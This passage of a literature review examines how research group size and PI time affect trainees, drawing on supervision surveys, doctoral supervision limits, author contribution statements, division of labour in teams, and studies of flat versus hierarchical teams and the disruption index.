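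A better test would use fixed effects, comparing each PI's mentees only with one another. The data would allow this, because Xing and colleagues calculated group size separately for each mentee. If scarce attention causes the gap, a PI's mentees should survive less often as the group grows, but if the gap comes from differences between theorists and experimentalists, it should disappear in this comparison.

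*Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training* (2026) treats fellow mentees both as rivals for the PI's guidance and as a source of support. The net effect of adding a mentee should show in what students produce during their training.

### Students who share a supervisor

A student's output during the doctorate is in one respect a better test of the attention they receive than their later career is, because it doesn't depend on how many academic posts are available. Corsini, Pezzoni and Visentin, in *What Makes a Productive Ph.D. Student?*, studied 77,143 people who completed STEM doctorates in France between 2000 and 2014. They counted how many other doctoral students each person's supervisor had during each year of the doctorate. The average was 1.76, and a fifth of students had none. Students published an average of 2.37 papers by the year after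 they defended their thesis.

Having one fellow student made no significant difference to the number of papers and was associated with slightly more citations. Each further student was associated with 0.12 (about 5%) fewer papers, fewer citations per paper and fewer co-authors. In the abstract of the published version, *What makes a productive research student?* (2022), Corsini and colleagues still associate having few fellow students with higher productivity.

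A supervisor's students would still publish more in total as their number grew. At the estimated rate, two students would publish about 4.9 papers between them and five would publish about 10.5, counting any joint papers more than once. The total would peak at about eleven students, but this is an extrapolation because few French supervisors had nearly that many.

The figure of 0.12 probably overstates the loss from a typical additional student. Corsini and colleagues held constant the total number of papers by a student's peers, so the estimate describes a new student who publishes nothing. The average peer published about 0.46 papers a year, and each additional paper a year by peers was associated with 0.13 more papers by the student. Including the new student's expected papers reduces the loss to about 0.06 papers.

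The data from Corsini and colleagues include only students who finished. If crowded groups lose more students before they graduate, the estimates miss part of the harm. Supervisors with many students may also differ from others in ways they did not measure. Corsini and colleagues checked whether differences in students' ability affected the results by controlling for participation in selective school mathematics contests, which reveals little about most students.

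By these estimates, a student with five more fellow students would publish about 0.3 to 0.6 fewer papers. That difference seems too small to cut survival rates nearly in half, so scarce attention probably explains some, but not most, of the gap that Xing and colleagues found.

### Mentors who train many people

Another study based on the Academic Family Tree seems to contradict Xing and colleagues. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, followed life scientists who had both a doctoral and a postdoctoral mentor. They, too, defined staying in academia as training at least one person. A mentee's odds of staying were 8.9% higher for each additional person the postdoctoral mentor trained per decade. About 40% of the mentees stayed, so five more trainees per decade would correspond to a rise to about 50%.

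One likely reason for the difference is that everyone in Liénard and colleagues' data had already become a postdoc. If big groups lose many people straight after the doctorate, those who remain may do well later, as they did in Xing and colleagues' data.

Gaps in the records could also produce this result. If a mentor and their former mentees all keep their entries up to date, both generations will appear to have trained more people than scientists with incomplete entries. In their final model, Liénard and colleagues could use only 2,109 of their 18,856 combinations of a trainee and two mentors, partly because information was missing.

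The postdoctoral mentor was generally a better predictor of a mentee's success than the doctoral mentor. Times Higher Education's *Postdoc publications ‘more important for career than PhD success’* (2025) describes a study of more than 45,500 postdocs in which publishing a well-cited paper as a postdoc was associated with a higher chance of staying in academia, while publishing one as a doctoral student was not. The groups Xing and colleagues studied mix students and postdocs, so the results may not apply equally to both.

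*The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) compares earlier and later students of prolific advisers, using a genealogy of 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. It calculates how many people each student could be expected to train by randomly reshuffling the links between advisers and students.

| Adviser's students over a career | When the student graduated | People the student later trained, compared with expectation |
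|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 3 | Any time | 37% more |
| 10 or more | First third of the adviser's career | 29% more |
| 10 or more | Last third of the adviser's career | 31% fewer |

The last two rows describe largely the same advisers, so lasting differences between advisers are unlikely to explain the contrast. Malmgren and colleagues suggest that prolific advisers may spend less time on each student as their careers progress, and that the students most interested in training others may seek out such advisers early in the advisers' careers. The decline with age may be specific to mathematics or to that period, because Liénard and colleagues found slightly better odds for mentees of older postdoctoral mentors.

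These results are about how many students an adviser trained over a lifetime, not how many they had at once. An adviser who trained ten students over forty years may rarely have had more than one or two at a time.

### Students whose professors were expelled

The strongest evidence that supervisors affect their students' careers comes from Nazi Germany, where the government expelled Jewish professors and others it considered politically unreliable. In a 2010 study of mathematics, the economist Fabian Waldinger found that doctoral students in departments that lost professors became less successful. Because the government did not choose whom to expel by how well their students were doing, this result is much harder to attribute to good students choosing good supervisors than the correlations in academic genealogies are.

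The expulsions removed good supervisors and could also have left each remaining professor with more students, so the fall in students' success does not show how much a student loses when a supervisor takes on one more person. According to Corsini and colleagues, a later study by Waldinger found that losing a brilliant peer had no effect on scientists' productivity. Losing a senior scientist may do the most harm to trainees, who also have the most to lose if a PI is short of time.

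## Surveys of how principal investigators spend their time

Xing and colleagues had no record of how much time PIs spent with their trainees, but other researchers have asked professors how they divide their week and doctoral students how much time their supervisors give them. The answers are rough, but they indicate some limits on how much supervision a PI can offer.

### How US professors divide their week

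Between October 2022 and March 2023, Myers, Tham and colleagues emailed a survey to 130,785 professors at 158 US universities with large research budgets (*New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research*, 2023). The 4,357 who completed it expected to work about 50 hours a week. According to *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), which uses the same survey, they expected to spend 39% of that time on research and 9% on raising money for it.

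Nearly a fifth of the respondents were in the humanities, where few people need large grants. The figures in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022) probably describe the head of a laboratory better. Its narrower sample of 2,640 professors expected to spend 20 hours a week on research, 7 on fundraising and 24 on everything else, including teaching, administration and clinical work. Seven hours a week is plausible for someone who applies for several grants a year. In *To Apply or Not to Apply* (2015), a survey of astronomers and psychologists, the leader of a proposal spent an average of 116 hours on it. At that rate, seven hours a week would be enough for nearly three proposals a year.

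The 20 hours of research include supervising other people, which Myers and colleagues did not ask about separately. Their teaching category covers advising that isn't part of the professor's own research, so one professor could count a meeting with a doctoral student as research while another counted it as teaching. *To Apply or Not to Apply* cites an older survey of 23,824 US faculty that used a narrower category, "research and scholarly writing". Faculty at public universities spent 10.7 hours a week on it in term time, and those at private universities 14.5. Supervision might account for some of the difference from 20 hours, but the older survey also included many less research-intensive institutions.

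Only 3.33% of the professors whom Myers and colleagues emailed completed the survey. Those who did had similar publication and grant records to those who didn't, although medical schools were underrepresented. Even so, professors who were too busy to answer may well work longer weeks and have less time for their trainees. Myers and colleagues compared some respondents' stated salaries with public records and found that about three quarters were within 30%, but there are no public records of hours to compare. The survey asked professors to forecast their hours over the next five years, to smooth out unusual years, and some may have described the week they hoped to have.

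The share of time spent on research also varied widely between professors, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. In a 50-hour week, a professor one standard deviation below the average would spend about 10 hours on research and supervision together, compared with about 30 hours for a professor one standard deviation above it.

### Time spent on grant administration

The Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of US government agencies and research institutions, has repeatedly asked PIs with federal grants how much of their research time goes on administrative requirements. More than 13,000 PIs, 26% of those it approached, replied in 2012. On average, they put the share at 42.3%. Chemistry World's *Survey finds principal investigators’ time taken up by grant writing* gives the breakdown:

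| Activity | Share of time on federally funded research |
|---|---|
| Writing proposals | 15.4% |
| Administration after the award | 13.6% |
| Writing reports | 7.6% |
| Administration before the award | 5.7% |

The National Academies give the same total for 2006, 42.3%, and 44.3% for 2018. The two-point rise is small enough that a change in who answered could explain it.

These figures are shares of the time PIs spend on federally funded research. People often misquote them as shares of a PI's whole working time, as Chemistry World does in its summary. In 2018, the 44.3% that went to administration came to about 12 hours a week, which implies about 27 hours of funded research time. Those 12 hours are roughly a quarter of a 50-hour week.

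Even that figure may be too high, because the partnership ran the surveys to help reduce paperwork, which gave PIs who resented paperwork a reason to reply. If the 74% who did not reply in 2012 spent an average of 30% of their research time on administration, the true figure for all PIs would be about 33%. The categories also overlap with supervision. A PI who writes a progress report has to go through the trainees' results, and may discover that a trainee has a problem.

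### Hours that supervisors give and students receive

The UK Council for Graduate Education surveyed 3,435 research supervisors in 2021. According to Times Higher Education's *PhD supervision ‘undervalued’ by UK universities* (2021), a doctoral student typically received about 60 hours a year from a main supervisor and 25 from a second one. Over 48 working weeks, that is about an hour and a quarter a week from the first and half an hour from the second. About 45% of respondents spent at least three hours a week in total on the students for whom they were the main supervisor.

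Students report less supervision than principal investigators do. In a Nature survey of 3,785 doctoral students in 107 countries, conducted in May and June 2025, about half said their supervisor spent less than an hour a week with them (Nature, 2025). The share was 61% in the UK, 60% in Germany and about 40% in India. *Charting the STEM PhD student landscape* (Powell, 2025) reports a share of 48% in the US, where only 43 of the 568 students had more than three hours a week. The UK share has changed little from the 63% reported in *PhD Life* (2020), which the UK think tank HEPI based on earlier surveys. HEPI also found that the average doctoral student worked 47 hours a week, so most students spend at least 97% of their working time without their supervisor.

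The British supervisors' average of 1.25 hours and the students' "less than an hour" may both be accurate, because supervisors may count time spent reading drafts, while students can count only time with their supervisor. A student who meets their supervisor for 90 minutes every two weeks also falls into the lowest band of Nature's survey, though few people would call that neglect.

Another reason is that most students are in larger-than-average groups. Suppose one PI gives two students three hours a week each, and another gives ten students 36 minutes each. Both spend six hours a week on supervision. If surveyed, the two PIs would give answers that average 1.8 hours per student, but ten of the twelve students would report 36 minutes.

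Multiplying students' answers by the size of the group is not a sound way to estimate a PI's supervision time, because it counts each group meeting once for every student. If a PI holds a one-hour meeting with eight students and then sees each of them for half an hour, the PI spends five hours. Each student reports an hour and a half, which adds up to twelve hours.

Universities don't seem to record the hours that supervisors really work, so their workload records may be no more reliable than memory. In 2021, only 52% of the British supervisors surveyed had a formal allocation of time for supervision. UKCGE repeated the survey in 2024 with 5,174 respondents. In the *UK Research Supervision Survey 2024 Report* (2024), UKCGE's chair, Doug Cleaver, described "a systemic mismatch" between the hours that supervisors worked and the hours that universities allocated. About 76% of those respondents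 frequently or always supervised with colleagues, so a student may get a fair amount of help even if each supervisor gives little.

### Contact time and satisfaction

In Nature's survey, 69% of students who had less than an hour a week with their supervisor were at least moderately satisfied with their doctorate, compared with about 82% of those who had more. The gap was a little smaller among American students (72% against 81%), though with samples of this size the true US difference could be from about 2 to 16 percentage points. American students with at least an hour a week were also more likely to say that the doctorate had matched their expectations (65% against 49%).

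Nature takes the results as a reason for supervisors to be more hands-on. More contact may well make students happier, but students whose projects are failing may also avoid their supervisors, and kind, well-organised supervisors probably meet students more often and help them in other ways too. Comparisons between countries give little support to the idea that hours matter most. By Powell's figures, 76% of students were satisfied in both India and the UK, although students in the UK were about one and a half times as likely to have less than an hour a week with their supervisors.

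Many students seem content with little contact. Advance HE, a UK higher education charity, received 35,475 responses to its 2025 survey of research students, almost all from British universities. According to Wonkhe's *Students are, in the main, satisfied* (2025), 92% were satisfied with how much contact they had with their supervisor. When Nature asked students for the best thing their supervisor had done, 10% mentioned freedom or flexibility and 7% being available.

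Nature's sample may also be unrepresentative. Fawcett (2026) points out in *More than academia* that students chose whether to take part, that only 201 of them were in the UK, and that the number of respondents worldwide had fallen from 6,320 in 2019. Unhappy students may have been more willing to answer a journalist's questionnaire than their own university's, or more afraid to criticise a supervisor in the university's.

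None of these results relates hours of supervision to the size of a student's group, the student's progress or whether the student finishes. The French study by Corsini and colleagues comes closest, but it counted each supervisor's students rather than hours, so it can't show the effect of an additional hour. A university could estimate that effect fairly cheaply by having supervisors log their meetings for a year and comparing the logs with later completion records. It would need to allow for supervisors giving extra time to struggling students, which could make supervision look harmful.

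### Formal limits on doctoral students

Some governments and universities limit how many doctoral students one person may supervise. India's national limits depend on academic rank. Under the University Grants Commission's *Minimum Standards and Procedures for Award of Ph.D. Degree Regulations, 2022*, an assistant professor may supervise four doctoral students at a time, an associate professor six and a professor eight.

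British universities set their own limits on how many students one person may supervise. The University of Southampton's *Supervisory Loading* policy allows the equivalent of six full-time students, and no more than ten students in total, including part-timers. The University of Leicester normally allows the equivalent of nine full-time students and at most twelve students in total, with separate weightings for first and second supervisors. Oxford Brookes University normally allows one person to be the lead supervisor of up to six full-time students and the second supervisor of up to six more.

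These limits look more like conventions than research findings. It is hard to see what evidence could justify a limit of six students at Southampton but nine at Leicester, and no study of supervision has found that students start to do badly at either number. India's limits rise with rank, which makes sense if experienced supervisors need less time per student, but senior professors also tend to have more administrative duties.

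Supervisors' own preferences are closer to the lower limits. Clegg and Gower, in *PhD supervisors need better support, recognition and reward*, report that 94% of respondents to the 2021 UK survey did not want more than six students, and 57% preferred three or four. Early-career researchers preferred one or two. The number supervisors find comfortable may not be the best number for students or for output. Some respondents had eight or more students, and many were unsure whether their university had a limit.

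According to the University of Cambridge's *Degree Committee policy research student supervisor ratios*, the chemistry department may consider how many of a supervisor's previous students finished, the structure of the group and the other demands on the supervisor's time, as well as the number of students. This seems better than a uniform limit because professors differ so much in the time they have. However, a completion rate based on five or six former students is noisy, and new supervisors don't have one yet.

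These limits apply only to doctoral students, so they do not cap the size of a research group. A PI at Southampton with six students could also have six postdocs and four technicians. If each student received the British average of 1.25 hours a week from a main supervisor, six students would take 7.5 hours of a PI's week, eight would take 10 and nine would take about 11.

### One week divided among 4, 8 and 12 trainees

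Combining these surveys gives a rough time budget for one PI. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* reports a 51-hour week, of which 24 hours go to teaching, university administration and other duties, leaving 27 for research and fundraising. If proposals, reports and other grant requirements take 12 of those hours, as in the 2018 figures from the Federal Demonstration Partnership, the PI has 15 left for supervising trainees and doing their own research. The two surveys cover different people, but both imply about 27 hours of research time, so combining them is not unreasonable.

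The table shows three ways to divide the 15 hours. The PI can spend all of them on supervision, keep five for their own research, or give each trainee 1.25 hours and keep the rest.

| Trainees | Hours each, if all 15 go on supervision | Hours each, if the PI keeps 5 | Hours the PI keeps, if each trainee gets 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 0 |

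With four trainees, a PI can give each twice the British average supervision time and still have five hours for their own research. With eight, the PI can just give each the average. A PI with twelve trainees has to give up their own research, give each trainee less than an hour, or have postdocs do some of the supervising. In the model of limited supervision time, 10 to 15 hours would be enough for five to seven mentees if each needed an hour a week before supervision began to help. If half an hour were enough, the same time would cover ten to fifteen mentees.

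The 15-hour figure is uncertain. If the 20 hours professors reported for research already excluded grant administration, the PI would have all 20 and could give twelve trainees 1.25 hours each, with five hours left over. A PI with a heavy teaching load might have fewer than ten hours.

The budget also assumes that fundraising and administration take the same time for any group size, which makes large groups look easier to run than they are. The professors in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* expected seven hours of fundraising a week to bring in an average of $130,000 a year. At that rate, raising one postdoc's stipend of $62,652 takes about 3.4 hours a week, nearly three times the 1.25 hours spent supervising the postdoc. A well-funded PI probably needs less time, because one large grant can support several people, and fellowships or teaching posts pay for some trainees.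 But a PI who has to raise twelve salaries may run out of time for fundraising before running out of time for supervision.

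## Author contribution statements and the division of labour

A PI who is short of time can delegate tasks as well as supervision. If one member runs all the experiments and another does all the statistics, the PI doesn't have to teach everyone every part of a project. Many journals now ask authors to list who did what on each paper, which gives information about how groups divide their work that time surveys don't.

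### How statements become data

A contribution statement, usually placed at the end of a paper, briefly lists the tasks each author carried out. Journals introduced these statements in the late 1990s but used many different sets of categories for more than a decade. In 2015, medical journals and standards organisations established a common list of 14 roles, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), as *Investigating the division of scientific labor using the Contributor Roles Taxonomy* explains. The roles include conceptualization, software, formal analysis and supervision. *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026) cites a count from one large database in which about 850,000 papers from 2024, or 22.5% of those with available full text, gave CRediT roles.

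The first large analysis of contribution statements used papers from before CRediT. In *Contributorship and division of labor in knowledge production* (2016), Larivière, Desrochers and colleagues collected 87,002 papers from PLOS journals, which require a statement with every paper. The statements contained 20,667 different labels. The researchers corrected typing errors and merged labels with the same meaning, such as "writing the paper" and "writing the manuscript", which left five common tasks and a category for everything else. They recorded which tasks each author did on each paper, a total of 632,799 entries, and used a citation database to find the year of each author's first publication.

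### What the statements miss

Contribution statements give the type of each author's contribution but not its extent, so an author who ran one test and an author who spent two years in the laboratory can both appear under "performed the experiments". The verbs are also vague. "Analyzed the data" could mean choosing a statistical model or running a script that someone else wrote. *Measuring research output*, a textbook chapter, adds that authors fill in the statements from memory and have little motivation to be accurate. It cites a survey in which a third of respondents thought the statements were no more informative than the order of the names.

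Contribution statements omit people who are not authors. In Ross and colleagues' payroll data, most research staff were not authors. *Measuring research output* notes that a researcher may become an author for a task that would not earn a paid technician authorship, and that people with technical roles are more often missing from highly cited papers. Leaving out technicians, who are among the most specialised members, makes groups look less specialised than they are. Honorary authors, who contributed little or nothing, also distort the data. Larivière and colleagues cite studies that found them on 18% to 19% of sampled biomedical articles.

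Authors also negotiate credit on unequal terms. Social Science Space (2026), in an article about a survey of more than 3,500 researchers in 12 countries, notes that researchers may disagree about how to weigh writing against collecting data, and may keep quiet for fear of seeming difficult to work with. A student is unlikely to dispute a PI's claim to have designed a study. Contribution statements are therefore better evidence of who did the routine work than of who had the ideas.

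### Which tasks go together

The average author in the PLOS data did about 2.3 of the five tasks. The table shows how common each task was and the average time since the first publication of the authors who did it.

| Task | Share of author entries | Mean years since first publication |
|---|---|---|
| Conceived and designed the experiments | 45.6% | 13.2 |
| Contributed reagents, materials or analysis tools | 34.8% | 12.7 |
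| Wrote the paper | 45.5% | 12.6 |
| Analysed the data | 50.6% | 10.5 |
| Performed the experiments | 49.3% | 6.8 |

Authors who wrote the paper usually also designed the experiments and analysed the data. Those who did only one task most often performed experiments. Senior authors rarely did experiments but often continued to analyse data. This pattern looks like that of a laboratory in which the principal investigator plans and writes while trainees do the bench work.

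Larivière and colleagues did not follow the same people over time, so their results do not establish that trainees move from experiments to design as they gain experience. Survivorship bias could produce the same pattern if scientists who never design a study tend to leave research.

First authors did more than 82% of the five tasks in every discipline. Last authors did 60% to 68%, and middle authors did 42% (in biomedical research) to 59%. In laboratory sciences the first author is often a student or postdoc, so many trainees evidently take part in every stage of a project. A contribution statement describes a person's role on one paper, which can be much narrower than their work over a year. The same student may do everything on their own paper and only run an assay for a colleague's.

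The division of labour varied considerably by field. In biomedical research and clinical medicine, which together made up 88% of the papers, no more than 10% of authors did all five tasks and 27% to 29% did only one. In mathematics and physics, which each accounted for less than 1% of the papers, about a quarter did all five. Larivière and colleagues attribute the result in physics to a tradition of sharing credit generously rather than to physicists doing equal work.

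### Specialisation in larger author teams

Carolin Haeussler and Henry Sauermann used contribution statements from 12,964 articles to study how the division of labour changes with the number of authors. *Scientists are more specialized in larger and interdisciplinary teams* (2020) reports their finding that members of larger teams share fewer tasks and specialise more.

Some increase in specialization is almost inevitable as teams grow. Suppose that a paper involves five tasks and that each needs two people. Authors in a team of four will average 2.5 tasks each, while those in a team of ten will average only one. A large team could avoid this only by putting more people on each task, which would often be wasteful.

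The PLOS figures show a similar pattern. In biomedical research and clinical medicine, an average of 50% to 60% of a paper's authors took part in any given task, for most tasks. When all author entries were pooled, which gives more weight to papers with many authors, the shares were 35% to 51%. A smaller proportion of authors therefore took part in each task on papers with long author lists. Writing was the most widely shared task in nine of the twelve disciplines, with about 70% to 80% of authors taking part. In biomedical research, clinical medicine and chemistry, the most widely shared task was data analysis.

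The effect of combining disciplines is less clear. The 2020 study found more specialisation in interdisciplinary teams, but *The Division of Labor in Teams*, an earlier draft by Haeussler and Sauermann, found less division of labour in interdisciplinary projects. Each could be right for a different kind of team. A biologist and a statistician have an obvious way to split a project, whereas two people who each know some biology and some statistics may do most of it together.

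Because author teams are not research groups, none of this shows how a PI organises a laboratory.

### Rules and layers in large projects

Surveys can cover supervision and rules, which contribution statements hardly mention. In *The bureaucratization of science*, Walsh and Lee (2015) used survey data on scientific projects to test whether larger ones come to resemble small firms. *Rethinking Science as a Vocation*, by Lee and Walsh, lists the four features they looked for as division of labour, standardisation, hierarchy and decentralisation. In a laboratory, these might mean that one person does all the imaging, everyone follows a written protocol, students report to postdocs, and postdocs approve routine experiments without asking the PI.

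Larger projects had more of this structure, but each additional person added less of it. Going from five people to ten would therefore change how a project runs more than going from 25 to 30. This makes sense if a leader can direct a handful of people informally but needs rules and deputies once the group grows slightly larger. For some features, the effect of size also depended on how much researchers in a field rely on one another's work.

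The data probably come from the survey that Lee, Walsh and Wang (2014) describe in detail in *Creativity in scientific teams*. They sampled 9,428 papers published between 2001 and 2006 across 22 fields, about 3,000 of which were among the most cited 1% in their field. They could approach a US author for 8,864 of the papers, and 2,327 (26%) completed the questionnaire. Respondents rated, on a five-point scale, whether the project had "a strict division of labor". Most respondents were first, last or contact authors, and a technician might have described the same project differently. A project could also include people from several research groups.

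### CRediT statements after ChatGPT

The division of labour may be changing again as researchers use AI. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, analysed CRediT statements from 117,211 papers published in PLOS ONE between 2018 and 2025. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, fewer authors took part in each task than expected from the earlier trend, especially in conceptualization, carrying out the research and writing. Authors also did a narrower range of tasks and overlapped less with their colleagues.

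Bianchini and Coroama's explanation for the shift is that language models let one person do work that used to need a colleague's help. Other things also changed after 2022, and the study covers only one journal. However, the shift was concentrated in teams whose members had never worked together, and was much weaker in teams whose members had all collaborated before. A new submission form or editorial policy would probably have affected both kinds of team. The people who form new teams may also have changed, so this evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

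Author contribution statements so far suggest that people are doing fewer tasks, with fewer colleagues involved in each. They do not yet show AI turning specialists into generalists, even though a biologist with a language model can write code.

### Gains from specialisation and the errors it can hide

Specialists get faster with practice, and a group needs only one person who can run a difficult instrument. Specialisation also frees leaders from routine work. Some alignment programmes employ research managers partly for this reason.

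Varied expertise may also help a team produce unusual work. Lee and colleagues found that novelty rose and then fell as author teams grew, and that differences in the variety of fields and tasks largely explained this pattern. They measured novelty by how rarely other papers cited the same pairs of journals. A team of specialists who each cite their own literature would score well even if their ideas were ordinary, so the benefit may be smaller than it appears.

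Divided work is harder to check. *Pathogenic organization in science* (Walsh, 2019) compared 195 retracted papers with 349 similar unretracted papers and, after adjusting for team size, found more retractions where there was more division of labour. Lee and Walsh explain in an article for the London School of Economics that the study measured division of labour as the share of tasks done by exactly one person. They write that people who receive a colleague's results lose sight of the uncertainties behind them, and that each member may assume someone else has checked. In one case, the accounting professor James Hunton was the only source of a project's data and gave co-authors only summaries.

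The Hunton case also shows why the correlation is hard to interpret. Someone who invents data has a reason to keep that task to themselves, so a strict division of labour can be a result of fraud as well as a cause. Honest mistakes are a better reason to worry about specialisation, but a count of retractions doesn't distinguish them from fraud. Lee and Walsh recommend independent checks, task rotation and overlap between neighbouring roles, and accept that these measures may reduce productivity.

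### Eight people organised in two ways

Suppose a group has eight members besides the PI and each project takes 24 person-months: 3 for design, 12 for experiments, 6 for analysis and 3 for writing. The PI could form four pairs and give each pair its own project. Alternatively, one person could design every project, four could run the experiments, two could analyse the data and one could write the papers. The table assumes that everyone works at the same speed and that everyone who works on a paper becomes an author.

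| | Organised by project | Organised by task |
|---|---|---|
| Projects finished per year | 4 | 4 |
| Pairs of people who pass work to each other | 4 | 14 |
| Members who help design a project | 8 | 1 |
| Papers per member per year, full counting | 1 | 4 |
| Papers per member per year, fractional counting | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If specialists work 25% faster, each project needs 19.2 person-months instead of 24. But organising by task also creates three handovers per project, from design to experiments, from experiments to analysis and from analysis to writing. If each handover takes one person-month of explanation and correction, the group finishes about 4.3 projects a year. If each takes two, it finishes only 3.8, fewer than the four pairs would. The break-even point is 1.6 person-months per handover. Handovers in routine work with clear specifications might take much less than that, while those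 in exploratory work, where people often have to return to the design after the analysis, could easily take more.

Organising by task also makes a group more vulnerable to departures. If the only writer leaves, all four projects stop, whereas if a member of one of the pairs leaves, only that pair's project slows.

The largest difference is in training, because only one member of the group organised by task learns to design a project. Rotating the design role every three months would help, but it would take two years for all eight members to have a turn. Most mentees in a programme lasting a few months would leave before their turn. A PI could instead keep the pairs and give specialists only the work that teaches little after the first few attempts, such as maintaining equipment.

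### Careers in supporting roles

Lee and Walsh argue that large, bureaucratic projects push trainees to specialise too early. Such trainees may become excellent at one technique without learning to choose a problem or carry a whole study through. In a passage that Georgia Tech quotes, Walsh and Lee predict more demand for "highly-specialized subscientists" and less for scientists who can do every part of a project.

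In 2018, Staša Milojević, Filippo Radicchi and John Walsh looked for this change in publication records. They followed people who published in astronomy, ecology and robotics, and classed those who were never first author as supporting scientists. The share of supporting scientists rose from about 25% in the 1960s to about 60% in recent cohorts. Careers also became shorter. Half of a recent cohort stopped publishing within five years, compared with 35 years for half of a 1960s cohort.

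Longer author lists would produce much of this rise even if groups trained people as before, because a paper has only one first author. Andalón and colleagues reported an average of 1.8 authors per paper for 1970 and 3.6 for 2004. If everyone published a single paper, 44% of people would have no first authorship at the 1970 average and 72% at the 2004 average. People who publish more than once have more chances to lead, so the true effect is smaller, but shorter careers reduce those chances. Someone who contributed to one paper as a student and then took a job in industry also counts as a supporting scientist, although they never made a career of supporting work.

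The trend is still a problem for people who stay in such roles. According to Georgia Tech, Walsh warns that universities may leave these specialists out if they design hiring, promotion and pay around PIs and graduate students. Permanent posts for skilled specialists would help those who prefer that work, and would let PIs delegate routine tasks without using trainees.

No one has tested whether early specialisation prevents people from becoming leaders. CRediT has now been in use long enough for researchers to follow individual trainees from their first papers. They could compare students of the same PI who did and did not contribute to conceptualization early on, and see which later led their own projects. PIs may give the more interesting roles to students who already seem promising, so even this comparison would probably exaggerate the benefit of early practice.

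## Citation data on flat and hierarchical teams

In *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) used contribution statements to compare flat teams, in which many authors share in leading the work, with hierarchical ones, and concluded that flat teams produce more original science. Their evidence covers more than 16 million papers, but it concerns author teams rather than research groups, and part of it relies on a disputed citation measure.

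### Leading and supporting authors

Xu and colleagues started with 89,575 contribution statements from *PLOS ONE*, *PNAS*, *Nature* and *Science*, about two thirds of them from *PLOS ONE*. They took the 25 most common activities and grouped those that the same authors tended to do together. The first group, leading work, consisted of conceiving, designing, leading, supervising, coordinating, interpreting and writing. The second was direct support, such as performing experiments and analysing data, and the third was indirect support, such as commenting and editing.

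The L-ratio is the share of a paper's authors who did leading work. Xu and colleagues call a team "tall", meaning hierarchical, if its L-ratio is below 0.5. A team of eight with two leaders has an L-ratio of 0.25 and is hierarchical, while a team of eight with five leaders has an L-ratio of 0.625 and is flat.

A team that is flat in this sense can still have a boss. If a PI and a student design a study and write it up together, their L-ratio is 1, even if the PI makes every decision.

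### Estimating the L-ratio of 16 million papers

Most papers have no contribution statement, so Xu and colleagues trained a neural network to identify leading authors from other information. Leading authors were more likely than average to be the first or corresponding author, and to have worked on the paper's topics or cited its references before. The network also used the length of each author's career and their previous papers, topics and citations. Roughly a fifth of the authors it labelled as leading were not leading authors, and it missed roughly a fifth of the actual leading authors.

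On papers with contribution statements, the estimated L-ratio had a correlation of 0.66 with the reported one and so accounted for about 44% of its variation. Xu and colleagues then estimated the ratio for 16,397,750 papers with at least two authors, going back to 1950.

Random errors of this size would usually hide a relation between the L-ratio and a paper's qualities rather than create one, but these errors may not be random. The network relies partly on seniority and past output, so it may label a team of equally experienced people as flat regardless of how they divided the work. It was also trained on papers published in four journals since 2003, which may be a poor guide to how physicists or chemists worked in the 1950s.

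A companion methods paper, *Quantifying Hierarchy in Scientific Teams* (Xu, Wu and Evans, 2022), tested the network on 30 Nobel Prize-winning papers with 171 authors in total. The network identified 31 of the 39 laureates, nearly as many as a method that uses later citations.

### Differences between flat and hierarchical teams

Xu and colleagues compared six outcomes.

| Outcome | Measure | Higher in |
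|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Chance of being among the 10% of papers with the most unusual combinations of topics | Flat teams |
| Development of existing ideas | How often later papers cite the work together with its sources | Hierarchical teams |
| Output of leading authors | Papers published that year | Hierarchical teams |
| Output of supporting authors | Papers published that year | Flat teams |
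| Early citations | Citations in the first ten years | Hierarchical teams |
| Late citations | Citations after twenty years | Flat teams |

Small teams tend to be flatter, so these differences could come from size alone. To test this, Xu and colleagues ran fixed-effects regressions, which follow the same author across different teams, and controlled for field, team size, and the authors' career ages and grants. The L-ratio still significantly predicted all six outcomes. By their estimates, giving a supporting author a leading role may raise novelty more than changing team size.

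Xu and colleagues report that the L-ratio increased the explained variation by 167% for the development of existing ideas and by 17% for novelty. These are relative gains, so it is hard to tell how large the effects are. A regression that went from explaining 1% of the variation to 2.67% would also have gained 167%.

The results for authors' output are the hardest to interpret. Xu and colleagues counted everything an author published that year, including papers with other teams, so the structure of one team can explain only part of the total. The averages also depend on how they sorted authors into leading and supporting roles. Suppose four authors publish 10, 4, 1 and 1 papers a year. If only the first is a leading author, leading authors average 10 papers and supporting authors average 2. If the second is also a leading author, the averages fall to 7 and 1, although nobody's output has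 changed. This could help explain why leading authors seem less productive in flat teams, but not why supporting authors seem more productive.

The finding on late citations can only cover papers more than twenty years old. A PI who needs to renew a grant in five years would see the early advantage of hierarchical teams but not the later advantage of flat ones.

### The disruption index and team size

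Xu and colleagues measured the development of existing ideas with the disruption index, reversing its sign. The index for a paper is

*D* = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

where *F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *R* is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. It runs from −1 to 1. If 30 later papers cite only the paper, 10 cite it together with its references and 60 cite only the references, *D* is (30 − 10)/100, or 0.2.

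Wu and colleagues found that papers became steadily less disruptive as author teams grew. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write one of the most cited 5% of papers, but their papers were 72% more likely to be among the most disruptive 5%. Teams of ten were 50% more likely to write a highly cited paper, but their papers were rarely among the most disruptive.

Some of this difference arises because small teams have different people and study different topics. Nearly two thirds of it remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same author and allowed for their content. But small teams funded by major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones, so giving grants to small teams may not produce the more disruptive work a funder hopes for.

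Good science can score low on disruption. Wu and colleagues give the example of a paper on creating a Bose-Einstein condensate, a state of matter that physicists had predicted long before. Later papers almost always cite it together with earlier work, so its score is low, but the research won Wolfgang Ketterle a Nobel Prize.

### Longer reference lists

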